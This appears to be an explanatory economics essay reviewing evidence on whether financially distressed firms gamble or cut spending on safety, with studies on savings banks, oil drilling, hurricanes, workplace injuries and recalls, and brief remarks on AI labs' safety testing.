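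"Safer" here means the firm's income is more predictable. A software company short of cash might abandon an ambitious new product and sell more of an existing one, skipping a three-month security review. This would make its income steadier but leave its customers more exposed to security flaws.

### Running down a good name

A reputation for quality is also an investment. The firm pays for good materials or careful testing today and benefits later, when satisfied customers return. It is tempted to skimp when customers can judge the product only after they buy it, because if they could judge it beforehand, skimping would lose the sale at once.

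Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can lower a firm's value by making its promise of quality less believable. In their model, some producers can make only good products, others can choose to make bad ones, and customers do not know which kind a producer is. Noe, Rebello and Rietz (2012), in *Product Market Efficiency*, use the same model and give the example of infant formula in China, where parents discovered in 2008 that producers could substitute poor ingredients without changing how the product looked.

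Suppose customers will pay 100 for a product they believe is good. Making it well costs 80 and making it cheaply costs 60, so a year of skimping brings in an extra 20. Customers then find out and never return. If the profits from keeping them are worth 60 to the owners, skimping pays when

20 > 60 × the owners' chance of keeping the firm

which means whenever that chance is below one in three. Debt makes the temptation stronger even if the firm's chance of survival stays the same. If lenders would take half of the later profits, the owners have only 30 to lose, and they skimp whenever their chance of keeping the firm is below two in three.

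However, Maksimovic and Titman found that debt may strengthen a firm's promise of quality when its assets would fetch a high price in liquidation. This exception is more likely to apply to an airline with modern aircraft than to a company whose main asset is its staff.

Whether owners skimp also depends on when outside investors are paid. Noe and colleagues studied investors who receive a share of this year's cash and nothing afterwards. If that share is 60%, the owners keep only 8 of the 20 saved by skimping but bear the whole loss of future business, so they skimp only if their chance of keeping the firm is below about 13%. In a laboratory test of the idea, volunteers played entrepreneurs, investors and consumers. The entrepreneurs chose high quality more often when short-term outside investors financed production than when they used their own funds. A long-term bond has the opposite effect,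 because the owners keep all of the immediate saving and the bondholders share the later loss.

However, the calculation assumes that skimping does not affect whether the firm survives the year. If the firm would miss a payment and fail without the 20 saved, the owners can benefit from its reputation later only if they skimp now.

### When customers leave first

Customers who know that the firm is in trouble can make the same calculation. Suppose a badly made product is worth only 50 to them, and they learn that the owners have a 30% chance of keeping the firm. They expect the owners to skimp on quality, so they offer no more than 50. Since even the cheap version costs 60 to make, the firm stops selling before it has cheated anyone. An honest firm also loses its customers if it cannot prove that it is honest.

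Owners who expect customers to leave at the first sign of trouble have a reason to act well before it starts. They can borrow less, or let an outside inspector check the product so that customers don't have to take its quality on trust. A long warranty is less convincing, since a bankrupt firm may never honour it.

Customers' fears can also come true because customers act on them. Suppose the owners' chance of keeping the firm is 60% if customers stay and 10% if they leave. If everyone stays, the owners have good reason to maintain quality, so the customers were right to stay. If everyone leaves, anyone who returns would probably get a bad product, so leaving was also right. A rumour could determine which of these happens to the same firm.

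This works only if customers know about the firm's finances and would be harmed by the defect themselves. They have much less reason to leave if the harm would fall on strangers.

### What happens to each kind of safety spending

The table sorts safety spending by what each kind of financial pressure would do to it.

| | Gambling for resurrection | Debt overhang | Shortage of cash | Little future to protect |
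|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality customers can check | Kept if the gamble depends on sales | Cut if lenders would take the extra income | Kept, because it brings in cash soon | Kept |
| Quality customers cannot check | Cut to pay for the gamble | Cut, especially if it prevents rare losses | Cut, unless a failure would soon drain cash | Cut, unless the fear of losing customers restrains the firm |
| Long-term research | Kept only if it might rescue the firm in time | Cut if lenders would take most of the gain | Cut early | Cut |
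| Delay before release | Shortened if debts fall due soon | Shortened if lenders would bear a failed launch | Shortened, unless a failed launch would use up the cash | Shortened if customers cannot tell |

An AI lab's business customers can check whether a model does their work reliably, but they can't easily check how thoroughly the lab tested for rare and dangerous abilities. Such testing therefore belongs in the second row. Alignment research belongs mostly in the third.

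Taking more risk and spending less on the future are separate predictions, and long-term research is the clearest example. Suppose a research project costs 10 and has a 10% chance of returning 200 in five years. If the debt fell due in six years, the owners of the firm with assets of 100 and debts of 120 would fund the project, because their average payoff is 0.1 × (300 − 120) = 18, more than the 10 they would spend. The same owners refused a certain return of 25 on the same spending. A debt-free firm with a year's cash left would drop the research, because its cash would run out before any return arrived.

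One prediction can also hold without the other when firms make identical cuts. Suppose two struggling firms each cut 10 from product testing. The first spends it rushing out an ambitious new product, and the second keeps it in the bank to pay wages. The first firm's finances become riskier and the second's become safer, but both now sell products they have tested less.

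## Do distressed firms in fact take more risk?

Some distressed firms take more risk, but others become more cautious as they approach default. The clearest cases of gambling are banks with government-insured deposits and companies in moderate trouble whose lenders had not yet stepped in.

A simple comparison of weak and strong firms can't show whether distress causes risk-taking, because risky decisions also cause distress. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2018) found both patterns in the same data on American companies. Firms with a higher chance of default moved into riskier lines of business over the following ten years, and firms that had already moved into riskier business later came closer to default. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs an event that pushes some firms towards default, or changes their incentives, for reasons unrelated to their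 own plans.

To establish risk-shifting, a study has to show that distress makes firms take more risk and that the new risks left lenders or others worse off. The second part is needed because some of the extra risk in Leland's model was not a distortion.

### Savings banks: gambling or looting?

The American savings banks that failed in the 1980s in effect borrowed from their depositors, and from 1980 the government insured each account up to $100,000. Insured depositors had little reason to ask what a bank did with their money, so an insolvent bank could attract more deposits by offering a slightly higher interest rate. Unlike the lenders in Jensen and Meckling's model, these depositors did not charge owners in advance for expected risks, and the government's insurer charged careful and reckless banks the same premium.

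Savings banks did take more risk. In a 1997 study cited by Aretz and colleagues, Benjamin Esty found that the banks' assets became riskier in the 1980s and 1990s. FDIC economists Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut later put the total cost of the crisis at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Gambling cannot account for all of that cost, since hundreds of the banks were already insolvent in 1982 because of their old home loans.

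Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, offered a rival explanation, which they called bankruptcy for profit. They argued that some owners paid themselves more than their firm was worth and then let it fail, rather than betting on its success. Owners can do this when accounting rules are loose and penalties are light.

Suppose a savings bank lends 100 of insured deposits to a developer for an office block. The loan includes 20 for the first two years' interest and 5 for a fee, which the developer pays back to the bank. The bank reports income of 25, although it has only received its own money, and the owner takes the 25 as dividends and salary. In the third year the developer defaults, and the insurer repays the depositors. The owner is 25 ahead even if the building had no chance of finding tenants.

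A gambler needs the office block to have some chance of success and would at least check the site and the developer, which a looter has no reason to do. Akerlof and Romer pointed to Dallas, where construction kept booming after vacancies had soared, until the market collapsed. Someone betting on success would seem to have little reason to add offices to a city full of empty ones, though some owners may have hoped that tenants would return.

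An outsider should look for investments in long shots as a sign of gambling, and for large dividends, generous executive pay and loans to the owners' associates as signs of looting. Owners can also loot a firm that isn't in distress, as long as they have a way to take out more than their stake is worth.

### Investing when the future is unclear

Ordinary companies are harder to study than banks because their accounts rarely show how risky each project is. In *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, Eisdorfer (2008) instead looked at when firms invest.

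Uncertainty normally gives a firm a reason to wait. Suppose a firm has 100 in cash and can build a plant for 100, either now or in a year. A year from now, the plant is equally likely to be worth 115 or 105 in a calm market, and 130 or 90 in an uncertain one. A firm that waits will learn the plant's value before it has to decide. The table compares a firm that has no debt with one that must repay 120 in a year.

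| | Calm market, build now | Calm market, wait | Uncertain market, build now | Uncertain market, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debt: owners' average gain | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Debt of 120: owners' average payoff | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In the uncertain market, the debt-free firm gains by waiting, because it can avoid building a plant worth only 90. The indebted firm builds at once because its owners get 10 if the plant turns out to be worth 130, while if they wait, the lenders take all the cash.

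In 40 years of data, Eisdorfer found that healthy firms invested less when markets were more volatile, while distressed firms invested more. The distressed firms' investments also created less value at those times, as one would expect if owners were approving poor projects for the chance of a large win.

No individual firm controls market volatility, which is a strength of this test. But firms do not fall into distress at random, and distressed firms may be more common in industries that respond differently to uncertainty. The test also does not measure whether any particular project was a gamble.

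### Oil companies that drilled safer wells

Oil and gas companies publish much better evidence about the risks they take. American accounting rules distinguish exploratory wells, which look for new fields or reservoirs, from development wells, which go into reservoirs already proved to hold oil or gas. In *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, Gilje (2015) collected data by hand on how much 184 companies spent on each type between 1997 and 2010. About 26% of their exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of their development wells.

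If distressed firms gamble, we would expect them to do it through exploratory drilling, which can bring large returns quickly. Drilling a well takes between one and a few months, and in 13% of the yearly company records, discoveries were worth ten times what the company had spent on exploration.

Distressed companies drilled fewer exploratory wells. The average company put 32% of its investment into exploration, including buying unproved land. That share was about 7 percentage points lower for the most indebted quarter of companies, and about 8 points lower in the year before a bankruptcy, although only 16 companies in the sample went bankrupt.

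Those figures could also mean that companies borrowed more because they planned to drill safely. Gilje therefore examined the collapses in energy prices in 1998 and 2008. In January 2008, futures contracts implied an oil price of $94 a barrel for that December, but the actual price was $41. Natural gas prices fell less, so two companies with similar debts could suffer very different losses depending on their mix of oil and gas.

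The estimated chance of default rose from 3% to 44% in the harder-hit group, and from 4% to 18% in a comparison group that had started with similar debts. The harder-hit companies then cut the share of their investment going to exploration by about 24 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The two groups' total investment was similar afterwards, so the harder-hit companies had changed what they drilled rather than simply run out of money.

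The cuts came mainly from companies with more bank debt, shorter loans and stricter covenants. Yet none of the loan contracts restricted exploration. The covenants set financial tests, such as limits on debt, and Gilje concluded that these gave banks indirect influence. A company close to failing such a test knows that a few dry wells could let its bank demand repayment.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of weak and strong firms, but companies were not randomly assigned to banks, and cautious managers may be more willing to accept strict loans. A fall in prices could also make exploration less attractive for reasons unrelated to debt. Gilje checked for this and found no sign that price-driven changes in the value of a company's reserves normally affected its mix of wells.

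Two older studies also found little gambling. In one, Gregor Andrade and Steven Kaplan (1998) examined 31 companies that got into financial trouble after borrowing heavily in buyouts and similar deals. Gilje reports that the study found no evidence of unusually risky investments or acquisitions. A sample this small could miss a modest effect, and most of the companies were sound businesses with too much debt, so their owners may still have had something to lose.

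Joshua Rauh (2009) found that firms invested their pension funds more safely as their finances deteriorated, even though gambling with the funds would have been easy. A firm can move pension money from government bonds into shares within days, loan covenants do not forbid it, and a federal insurer covers much of the shortfall if the firm fails. But as long as the firm survives, it has to make up the fund's losses, and a sudden demand for cash would be especially harmful to a weak firm.

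### Moderate and severe distress

These studies may disagree partly because they treat all troubled firms alike. Aretz and colleagues compared what moderately and severely distressed firms did after a hurricane. Firms cannot predict where a hurricane will strike, and insurance covers just under half the losses. Among the firms hit, the average estimated chance of default rose from 7.5% in the month before the storm to a peak of 14.3% nine months after it. Among firms elsewhere, it rose only from 6.3% to 8.3%.

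The study covers 178 companies that were hit by hurricanes and had operated in more than one line of business. The researchers measured a company's risk by taking, for each of its lines, the share-price volatility of firms that operated only in that line. They kept each line's volatility fixed, so the measure changed only when a company moved money between lines. They called the safest 60% of firms healthy, the next 30% "ailing" and the riskiest 10% "distressed". The table compares the ailing and distressed firms.

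| | Moderately distressed | Severely distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of default within a year, all firms in the group | 5.9% | 53.4% |
| Change in risk after a hurricane, in percentage points | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Had breached a covenant in the two years before the hurricane | 18% | 52% |
| Failed by the tenth year after a hurricane | 35% | 29% |
| Failed over the same period without a hurricane | 23% | 33% |

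The moderately distressed firms became riskier, mainly by closing safe lines of business that had good prospects. Their risk rose by 1.2 points, which is small relative to the starting level of 28.5% but larger than 90% of the changes in the full sample. Firms that were healthy before a hurricane hardly changed.

The failure rates suggest that lenders lost money because of this. The hurricane alone does not seem to explain why more of the moderately distressed firms failed, because it should have hurt the severely distressed firms at least as much, and it did not. However, the sample could include only firms that survived for two years after the storm, so any severely distressed firm that gambled immediately and failed would be missing from the table.

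Aretz and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to the influence lenders gain when a firm breaches a covenant. To test this, they split the moderately distressed firms by whether they had recently breached a covenant. After a hurricane, firms that had not breached one increased their risk by 1.0 point relative to healthy firms, while firms that had breached one reduced it by 2.2 points.

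This comparison is the best evidence that lender control restrains gambling, because it holds the level of distress roughly constant. It is not conclusive, since the firms that breached covenants may have differed in other ways. The evidence that severely distressed firms became safer is weaker still. The researchers repeatedly picked firms at random to treat as hurricane victims. In 27% of these trials, the result for severely distressed firms was at least as extreme as the actual result, compared with only 3% for moderately distressed firms. The evidence better supports the conclusion that severely distressed firms did not increase their risk than the conclusion that they reduced it.

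### A court tells directors to consider lenders

The law can also protect lenders. In 1991, a Delaware court ruled on a dispute over MGM, the film company, which had gone bankrupt soon after a buyout. A bank, Credit Lyonnais, had replaced MGM's chief executive, and the controlling owner complained that the new one favoured the bank. Chancellor William Allen sided with the new chief executive, holding that when a company is near insolvency, its directors owe their duty to the whole enterprise and not just to its shareholders.

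A footnote to the ruling gives an example of risk-shifting in a lawsuit. A company's only asset is a $51 million judgment that the other side has appealed, and it owes its bondholders $12 million. It has a 25% chance of keeping the full sum, a 70% chance that the appeal court will cut it to $4 million, and a 5% chance of getting nothing. The judgment is therefore worth $15.55 million on average, so the company should accept a settlement of $17.5 million. But the owners would get only $5.5 million from the settlement, compared with an average of 0.25 × (51 − 12) = $9.75 million if they refused it. Allen wrote that directors who considered the company as a whole would settle.

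The ruling applied to companies incorporated in Delaware. *Fiduciary Duties and Equity-Debtholder Conflicts* (Becker and Strömberg, 2012) compares these companies, about 44% of the American public companies in its data, with others in the three years before the ruling and the three years after it. If directors had already been treating lenders fairly, the ruling should have changed nothing.

Among Delaware companies closer to default, profit volatility fell by about a ninth of its average level. These companies also invested more, by about 7% of the average, and raised about 15% more from selling new shares. Both increases would be expected if debt overhang had been holding the companies back and the ruling had eased it.

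The results for investment are more convincing than those for risk. Volatility rose at Delaware companies that were far from default, which the theory does not explain and Becker and Strömberg could not explain well either. The average effect on volatility across all the companies was zero. When they identified distressed companies in three other ways, the fall in volatility was clear only when they used high debt.

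Shareholders seem to have welcomed the ruling. On the day it was announced, Delaware companies' shares rose by 0.6% more than other companies' shares. Delaware companies' new bonds also had fewer covenants after the ruling. This fits Jensen and Meckling's view that owners have a reason to limit what they can do later.

Delaware's courts partly reversed the change in 2004 and 2007. Creditors could no longer sue directors for neglecting creditors' interests, but directors kept a defence against shareholders who complain that the board should have taken more extreme risks.

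### Bets that lenders do not watch

Chen and Duchin (2024), in *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Take Risk?*, tested whether distressed companies gamble with their spare cash, which covenants seldom restrict. They studied oil and gas companies after the oil price fell in 2014, and counted Treasury securities, bank deposits and money market holdings as safe and other financial assets, such as shares, corporate bonds and mortgage-backed securities, as risky.

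The 2019 draft of the study covers 122 oil and gas companies. Among those with large debts and bills due within a year, risky assets rose from 21% of financial assets in 2013 to 33% in 2016. The increase was much larger where lenders had less protection. At companies with little physical property to offer as collateral, the share rose from 27% to 46%, while at those with plenty of collateral it rose only from 16% to 21%, which could be chance. Companies that had not hedged against a fall in the oil price also shifted heavily into risky assets.

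The same companies drilled wells that were no riskier and, if anything, safer, as Gilje had found. Those that took more financial risk tended to take less risk in drilling. Chen and Duchin suggest that distressed companies replaced drilling risk with financial risk because securities pay off sooner and attract less notice.

These gambles were modest. By 2016, the companies with large short-term debts held 4.8% of their total assets in risky securities, up from 2.2%. If those securities had lost half their value, the companies would have lost 2.4% of their assets, and a gain of the same size would rarely have saved a company close to bankruptcy. A treasurer might also buy corporate bonds simply to earn more interest when the main business is doing badly. The study shows that distressed companies took more financial risk, but it gives much weaker evidence that their lenders lost money as a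 result.

### Managers who buy safety

Managers can also spend the owners' money on making the firm safer. Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied 2,209 firms whose workers had been exposed to chemicals that scientists later identified as carcinogens. The discovery meant a firm might have to pay large damages many years later. Asbestos claims had already bankrupted at least 85 companies.

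Firms typically responded to the new liability by buying large, unrelated businesses that produced steady cash, rather than by gambling at the expense of their future claimants. They paid for this growth mostly with shareholders' money. Firms at high risk of bankruptcy grew by 38% to 48% more than similar firms that did not face the liability. Firms at low risk did not grow on average.

Shareholders had reason to dislike these purchases. Compared with other buyers, the exposed firms paid takeover premiums 13.7 percentage points higher, and their share prices did about 1.3 points worse when they announced the deals. Gormley and Matsa conclude that managers were largely protecting themselves. Managers who expanded their firms significantly were less likely to lose their jobs later.

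The firms that were more answerable to outside shareholders did not grow, and instead paid more cash out to their owners. That left less money in the firm to compensate workers who later fell ill. Owners can therefore leave others with more of the loss without taking on any risky projects.

The study is a limited test of gambling for resurrection, because most of these firms faced a possible crisis that was still years away. It does show that managers may become more cautious when their firm's survival is in doubt, even at the owners' expense. Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, found similar behaviour after American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Managers protected by these laws held more cash and made over a quarter more acquisitions in unrelated industries, especially at firms in greater danger of distress. This suggests that shareholder pressure had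 kept some of them from playing safe.

### When risk-shifting appears

Whether a firm will gamble depends on how much debt it has, who can stop it and what they know, and how quickly a bet could pay off.

Weak lender control is the best-supported condition for risk-taking by distressed firms. After a hurricane, moderately distressed firms changed their risk in opposite directions depending on whether they had breached a loan covenant, and a breach gives lenders more control. Among oil companies, those with the strictest loans cut exploration the most. A firm that has borrowed heavily on loose terms is therefore more likely to gamble with its lenders' money than one whose bank reviews its accounts every quarter.

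Lenders also have to know that the firm is in trouble. Aretz and colleagues describe their 2013 study, which re-examined the distressed firms that invest more when markets are volatile. The pattern came from firms that outsiders had not yet identified as distressed, such as those still complying with their covenants. The danger may therefore be greatest while a firm's accounts still look acceptable, before newspapers report a crisis.

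Some lenders, such as the insured depositors of the savings banks, know about the trouble but have little reason to act. Chen and Duchin also cite Matthew Denes (2018), who found risk-shifting by distressed start-ups when the venture capital funds behind them had borrowed with government support. But insurance alone is not enough to cause risk-shifting. The pension funds that Rauh studied were insured too, and weak firms invested them more cautiously. The owner of an insolvent savings bank had almost nothing left to lose, whereas most of the firms with weak pension funds still expected to be in business the following year.

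Finally, the firm needs a bet that can pay off before its debts fall due. Securities can pay off in days and an oil well in months. Gilje doubts that research and development often can, because a project begun in a year of distress is unlikely to produce anything by the next year. The oil companies' drilling shows that a quick bet is not enough if lenders are watching. A loan about to expire makes a firm want fast results, but also makes it careful about any risk the lender can see. This may explain why short-term debt was associated with safer drilling in one study and riskier securities in the other.

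## Do firms short of cash spend less on safety?

Most studies find that firms short of cash have more workplace injuries, accidents and product recalls, which suggests that they spend less on preventing them. The increases are usually modest, and some firms with heavier debts are safer. Few researchers observe the spending itself, because companies generally do not track it. Much of it is staff time spent on training, or production lost while a faulty machine stands idle.

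### Injuries at American workplaces

The fullest study is *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), which covers 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. The data come from a government survey of the logs in which American employers must record any injury that needs more than first aid. On average, the workplaces had about 4 injuries per 100 employees each year, and slightly under a third of these injuries kept someone off work for a day or more.

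Cohn and Wardlaw thought safety spending would be especially easy to cut. Training and maintenance cost money immediately but pay off slowly, through less downtime and fewer lawsuits. Serious accidents are also infrequent, so a manager can't easily show investors how much money prevention has saved.

The first test, of debt, compared each workplace with itself in different years and allowed for trends in its industry and state. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points, a large rise equal to one standard deviation across the sample, its workplaces had about 5.6% more injuries per hour worked in the following year. The average workplace, with 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year, would have had nearly one more. Injuries that kept people off work rose by 6.5%, so the increase was not confined to minor injuries.

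Debt in the two previous years predicted injuries but debt in later years did not, so firms probably weren't borrowing to pay for accidents. But a new chief executive who borrowed heavily and also ran the factories badly could produce the same pattern. Injuries were not linked to a firm's cash or cash flow once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They did not treat these results as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

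For better evidence, they studied three events that changed how much cash some firms had, for reasons that seemed unrelated to safety. In 2004, a temporary tax break let American companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008, credit became scarce, and firms whose loans happened to fall due could not easily replace them. Between 2002 and 2009, large swings in the oil price changed the cash available to oil producers, some of which also owned workplaces outside the oil business.

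Cohn and Wardlaw matched each workplace affected by the event with a similar unaffected one and compared how their injury rates changed. The table shows how much injuries change when cash flow changes by one standard deviation, about 15% of a firm's assets.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax break on foreign profits | Those of firms with foreign profits, which gained cash | 8.7% fewer | The size of the windfall is an estimate |
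| Credit squeeze | Those of firms with large debts due within a year, which lost cash | 11.9% more | Injury trends already differed before the squeeze |
| Rise in the oil price | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers, which gained cash | 8.4% fewer | Only 150 workplaces, at 19 firms |

The actual changes in cash were smaller than one standard deviation. The affected workplaces' parent firms had foreign profits of about 4% of assets, so the tax break reduced injuries by only about 2.4%. The estimates are also imprecise. When Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry, the tax-break result was statistically significant in one model but not in another. Still, the three events affected largely unrelated sets of firms, and it is hard to think of one hidden cause that would explain all three results.

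The fall in injuries after the tax break points to a financing constraint more than to owners shifting losses onto lenders. The companies that gained from the tax break had made profits abroad, so most of them were probably not near default. If they could have raised money on reasonable terms, they would already have paid for any safety measure worth having, and the extra cash would have changed little. Debt seems to have made the constraint worse, because injuries responded more strongly to the tax break and the oil price at firms that owed more.

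Injuries also appear to cost shareholders money. A company whose injury rate was one standard deviation higher had a market value about 6% lower the following year, and Cohn and Wardlaw estimate the cost at roughly $99,000 per injury. Much of this may come from the higher wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The estimate is rough, because bad management could both lower a firm's value and raise its injury rate. But it suggests that firms short of cash gave up safety measures that would have benefited their shareholders. A firm has less to lose by neglecting a danger to strangers, because they don't negotiate wages with it.

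*Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) found that injury rates rose by 6% in the year after a state raised its corporate tax but did not fall after a tax cut. The second result conflicts with Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that a windfall made workplaces safer, though the tax study covered only 13 increases and 20 cuts.

The 6% also looks too large for a shortage of cash to explain. The average tax increase was 0.8 percentage points, so a company earning 10% on its assets would have paid extra tax worth less than 0.1% of its assets. Managers may instead have been trying to protect their reported profits, since the effect was strongest at firms that barely met stock-market analysts' forecasts.

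### Airlines, recalls and coal mines

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the operating margins (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) and accidents of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would have meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

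The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so it isn't just because some airlines have good managers who both make profits and avoid accidents.

The link between profits and accidents seems to come mostly from smaller airlines. Among the largest, profits had no clear effect on accidents. Rose also studied "incidents", hazardous events that fall short of an accident and happen far more often. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while at large airlines reported incidents rose with profits. Incident reports are less reliable than accident counts, because a careful airline may report more of its near misses. One explanation Rose offers for the difference between small and large airlines is that regulators watched the largest more closely, leaving them less room to cut safety.

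Debt has a less consistent effect on airline safety than profits do. A 1997 study by Georges Dionne and colleagues, which Cohn and Wardlaw cite, found some evidence that debt affected an airline's chance of an accident, but only if the airline owed more than its assets were worth. The theory predicts that owners of such airlines will care least about further losses.

*How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) found that airlines' service quality, measured by mishandled baggage and late flights, also fell when they were in financial distress. Bankruptcy affected quality differently from distress. One plausible reason is that an American airline that files for bankruptcy can stop paying most of its old debts while it reorganises, so it may have more cash for baggage handlers than before it filed.

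Product recalls follow a similar pattern in other industries. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that firms with more debt, or a higher chance of distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Firms with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls, which matches what happened to injuries in the credit squeeze. Recalls are expensive, so a firm short of cash has a reason to delay them, and the number of recalls may understate how many more defective products these firms sold.

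Deaths in China's coal mines were common enough to study directly. Nie and Zhao (2015), in *Financial Leverage and Employee Death*, counted 2,814 between 2001 and 2006. Mining firms with a debt-to-assets ratio 10 percentage points higher had about 4.3% more deaths. They also invested less in safety, which is unusually direct evidence that debt affects safety spending.

However, the link was clear only among firms with low or moderate debt. It was not statistically significant among the most indebted quarter of firms, so extreme distress does not explain the result. It was also only marginally significant when Nie and Zhao used deaths per employee instead of total deaths.

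These firms had little financial reason to protect their workers. Before 2005, compensation and fines totaled at most about $29,000 per death. Nie and Zhao estimate that deaths cost a typical mine less than 1% of its gross profit.

### Profit targets at healthy firms

Firms with enough cash can also cut safety. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, describes a 2017 study of 868 American companies by the accounting professors Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel. Analysts forecast a company's profit, and its share price tends to fall sharply if it misses the forecast. At companies that just met or slightly beat their forecasts, one employee in 24 was injured in a year, compared with one in 27 at other companies, which makes the injury rate about 12% higher.

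Companies that beat the forecast comfortably or missed it badly had lower injury rates. Caskey and Ozel argue that a small saving matters most when a company is close to its target, so managers raise workloads and cut spending on maintenance and training. The increase in injuries was smaller where more workers belonged to unions, where employers paid higher insurance premiums for injuries, and at companies that relied more on government contracts.

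Airlines seem to behave similarly. According to Brigham Young University, its researcher Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. An airline's chance of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% by which its results differed from its profit goal.

Madsen's result is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that accidents increase as profits fall. But Rose estimated only whether accidents generally rose or fell with profits, which could miss a peak among airlines close to their profit targets.

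BP was one of the world's most profitable companies in 2005, when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the federal Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve because of pressure to cut costs. A study that compared only distressed and healthy firms would have counted BP as healthy.

### Indebted firms with better safety records

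*Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, a working paper by Golbe and Filer later published in 2003, found that firms with more debt were generally safer. Golbe and Filer measured safety by how often inspectors found that a plant had broken the rules, using records of 5,492 safety inspections at 793 American plants between 1972 and 1987. Less profitable firms had worse records, as one would expect if they lacked cash. But firms with more debt had better records, especially when profits were low.

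Golbe and Filer suggest several reasons. Debt may force managers to run the firm more efficiently. Owners usually keep some stake in a distressed firm, so they have a reason to avoid a costly bankruptcy. The economists Evans and Gilpatric have also modelled this possibility. Or an indebted firm may favor safety measures that outsiders can check, such as better equipment, over ones they can't, such as a slower production line.

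If that last explanation is right, both results on debt could be true. An indebted company could install the machine guards that the rules require but cut training and speed up the line, and so have fewer violations and more injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw make a similar point, and add that Golbe and Filer had a small sample and did not compare each workplace with itself over time.

Golbe and Filer didn't count injuries because about a quarter of the inspection records had no figure for lost workdays, and many of the zeros in the rest probably stood for missing data. Cohn and Wardlaw's evidence is stronger because they had the injury logs and could follow the same workplaces over time.

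Private-equity buyouts are harder to reconcile with the idea that debt makes firms dangerous. A private-equity firm usually buys a company largely with borrowed money, which the company then has to repay. Yet a 2021 study by Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after buyouts. According to *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?*, which cites a 2017 version of the study, they argued that companies face less pressure for short-term results when they are no longer listed on the stock market.

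This fits Caskey and Ozel's finding about profit forecasts. But a buyout also brings new owners and often new managers, so we cannot isolate the effect of debt. The added debt may have made workplaces more dangerous while the other changes improved safety by more. Still, total debt alone is a poor guide to whether a company will cut safety.

### What happens when lenders take charge

The hurricane study suggested that lenders use the power they gain from a covenant breach to stop firms from gambling. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) examined how such a breach affects workers.

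One study covered 2,049 American companies between 2000 and 2017. Each had a loan that required it to keep either its net worth or its ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts above a minimum. A company just below the minimum is much like one just above it, except that its lenders can demand early repayment. If safety is noticeably worse just below the minimum, the lenders' power is a likely cause.

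In the year after a breach, regulators recorded 22% more health and safety violations. The increase was 25% when Chatterjee and colleagues used only companies within 20% of the minimum. Fines rose by about 83%.

Chatterjee and colleagues sometimes call these violations accidents, but regulators also act on complaints, and workers who expect to lose their jobs may complain more. Complaints are unlikely to explain all of the increase in violations, because injury and illness rates also increased in a separate test of larger workplaces in hazardous industries.

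The rise in violations was statistically significant at companies with few union members and at companies without a credit rating, but not at those with many members or a rating. However, the estimates for these groups were fairly close, so the study gives only weak evidence that unions or a credit rating protect workers after a breach.

Lenders can cause such harm without knowing anything about safety. They may charge more or lend less, which leaves the company with less to spend on everything. The company may also cut jobs to reassure them, which leaves the remaining staff with more work. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a study by Antonio Falato and Nellie Liang, who found that companies employed about 10% fewer people in the year after a breach.

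So the lender control that discourages large gambles may also lead to cuts in safety. Both effects make sense if lenders mainly want their money back, because a worker's injury almost never stops a company from repaying a loan the way a failed oil well can. The average company in the sample had a market value of about $1 billion and paid $5,591 a year in safety fines, so a lender would hardly notice if the fines doubled.

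Lenders may also want their money back before safety spending pays off. Suppose a firm can spend 2 on training that will save 1 in injury costs this year and 3 in later years. Owners who expect to keep the firm would gain 2 overall. But a lender whose loan is due in a year would prefer the firm to cancel the training, because the firm would have 1 less in cash when the loan came due and the lender would get none of the later savings.

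The same lender would want the firm to spend money on preventing an accident that could stop it repaying the loan, and would probably insist on this if it could.

A lender has less reason to insist on safety spending when an accident would harm only outsiders, unless the damages could bankrupt the firm. Even then, a lender with enough collateral would be repaid before the victims were.

### From common injuries to rare disasters

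Nearly all of this evidence concerns harms that happen often. American employers have to log injuries, insurers pay part of the cost and can raise an employer's premiums, and a firm that cuts maintenance may see the results within a year or two. There is no such record for a disaster that has never happened, so a firm could stop guarding against it and notice no difference for years. AI labs test for some dangers of this kind, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that could kill thousands.

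A firm short of cash might cut protection against rare disasters more than ordinary safety, because it would save money now and probably never see the consequences. In Caskey and Ozel's study, injuries rose less where insurance was more expensive, which suggests firms take more care when they expect to pay for the harm.

But regulators may also be strictest where a disaster would be worst. Feinstein's 1989 study of nuclear power plants, which Golbe and Filer cite, found no evidence that economic incentives affected safety. The same may not be true in an industry without close supervision.

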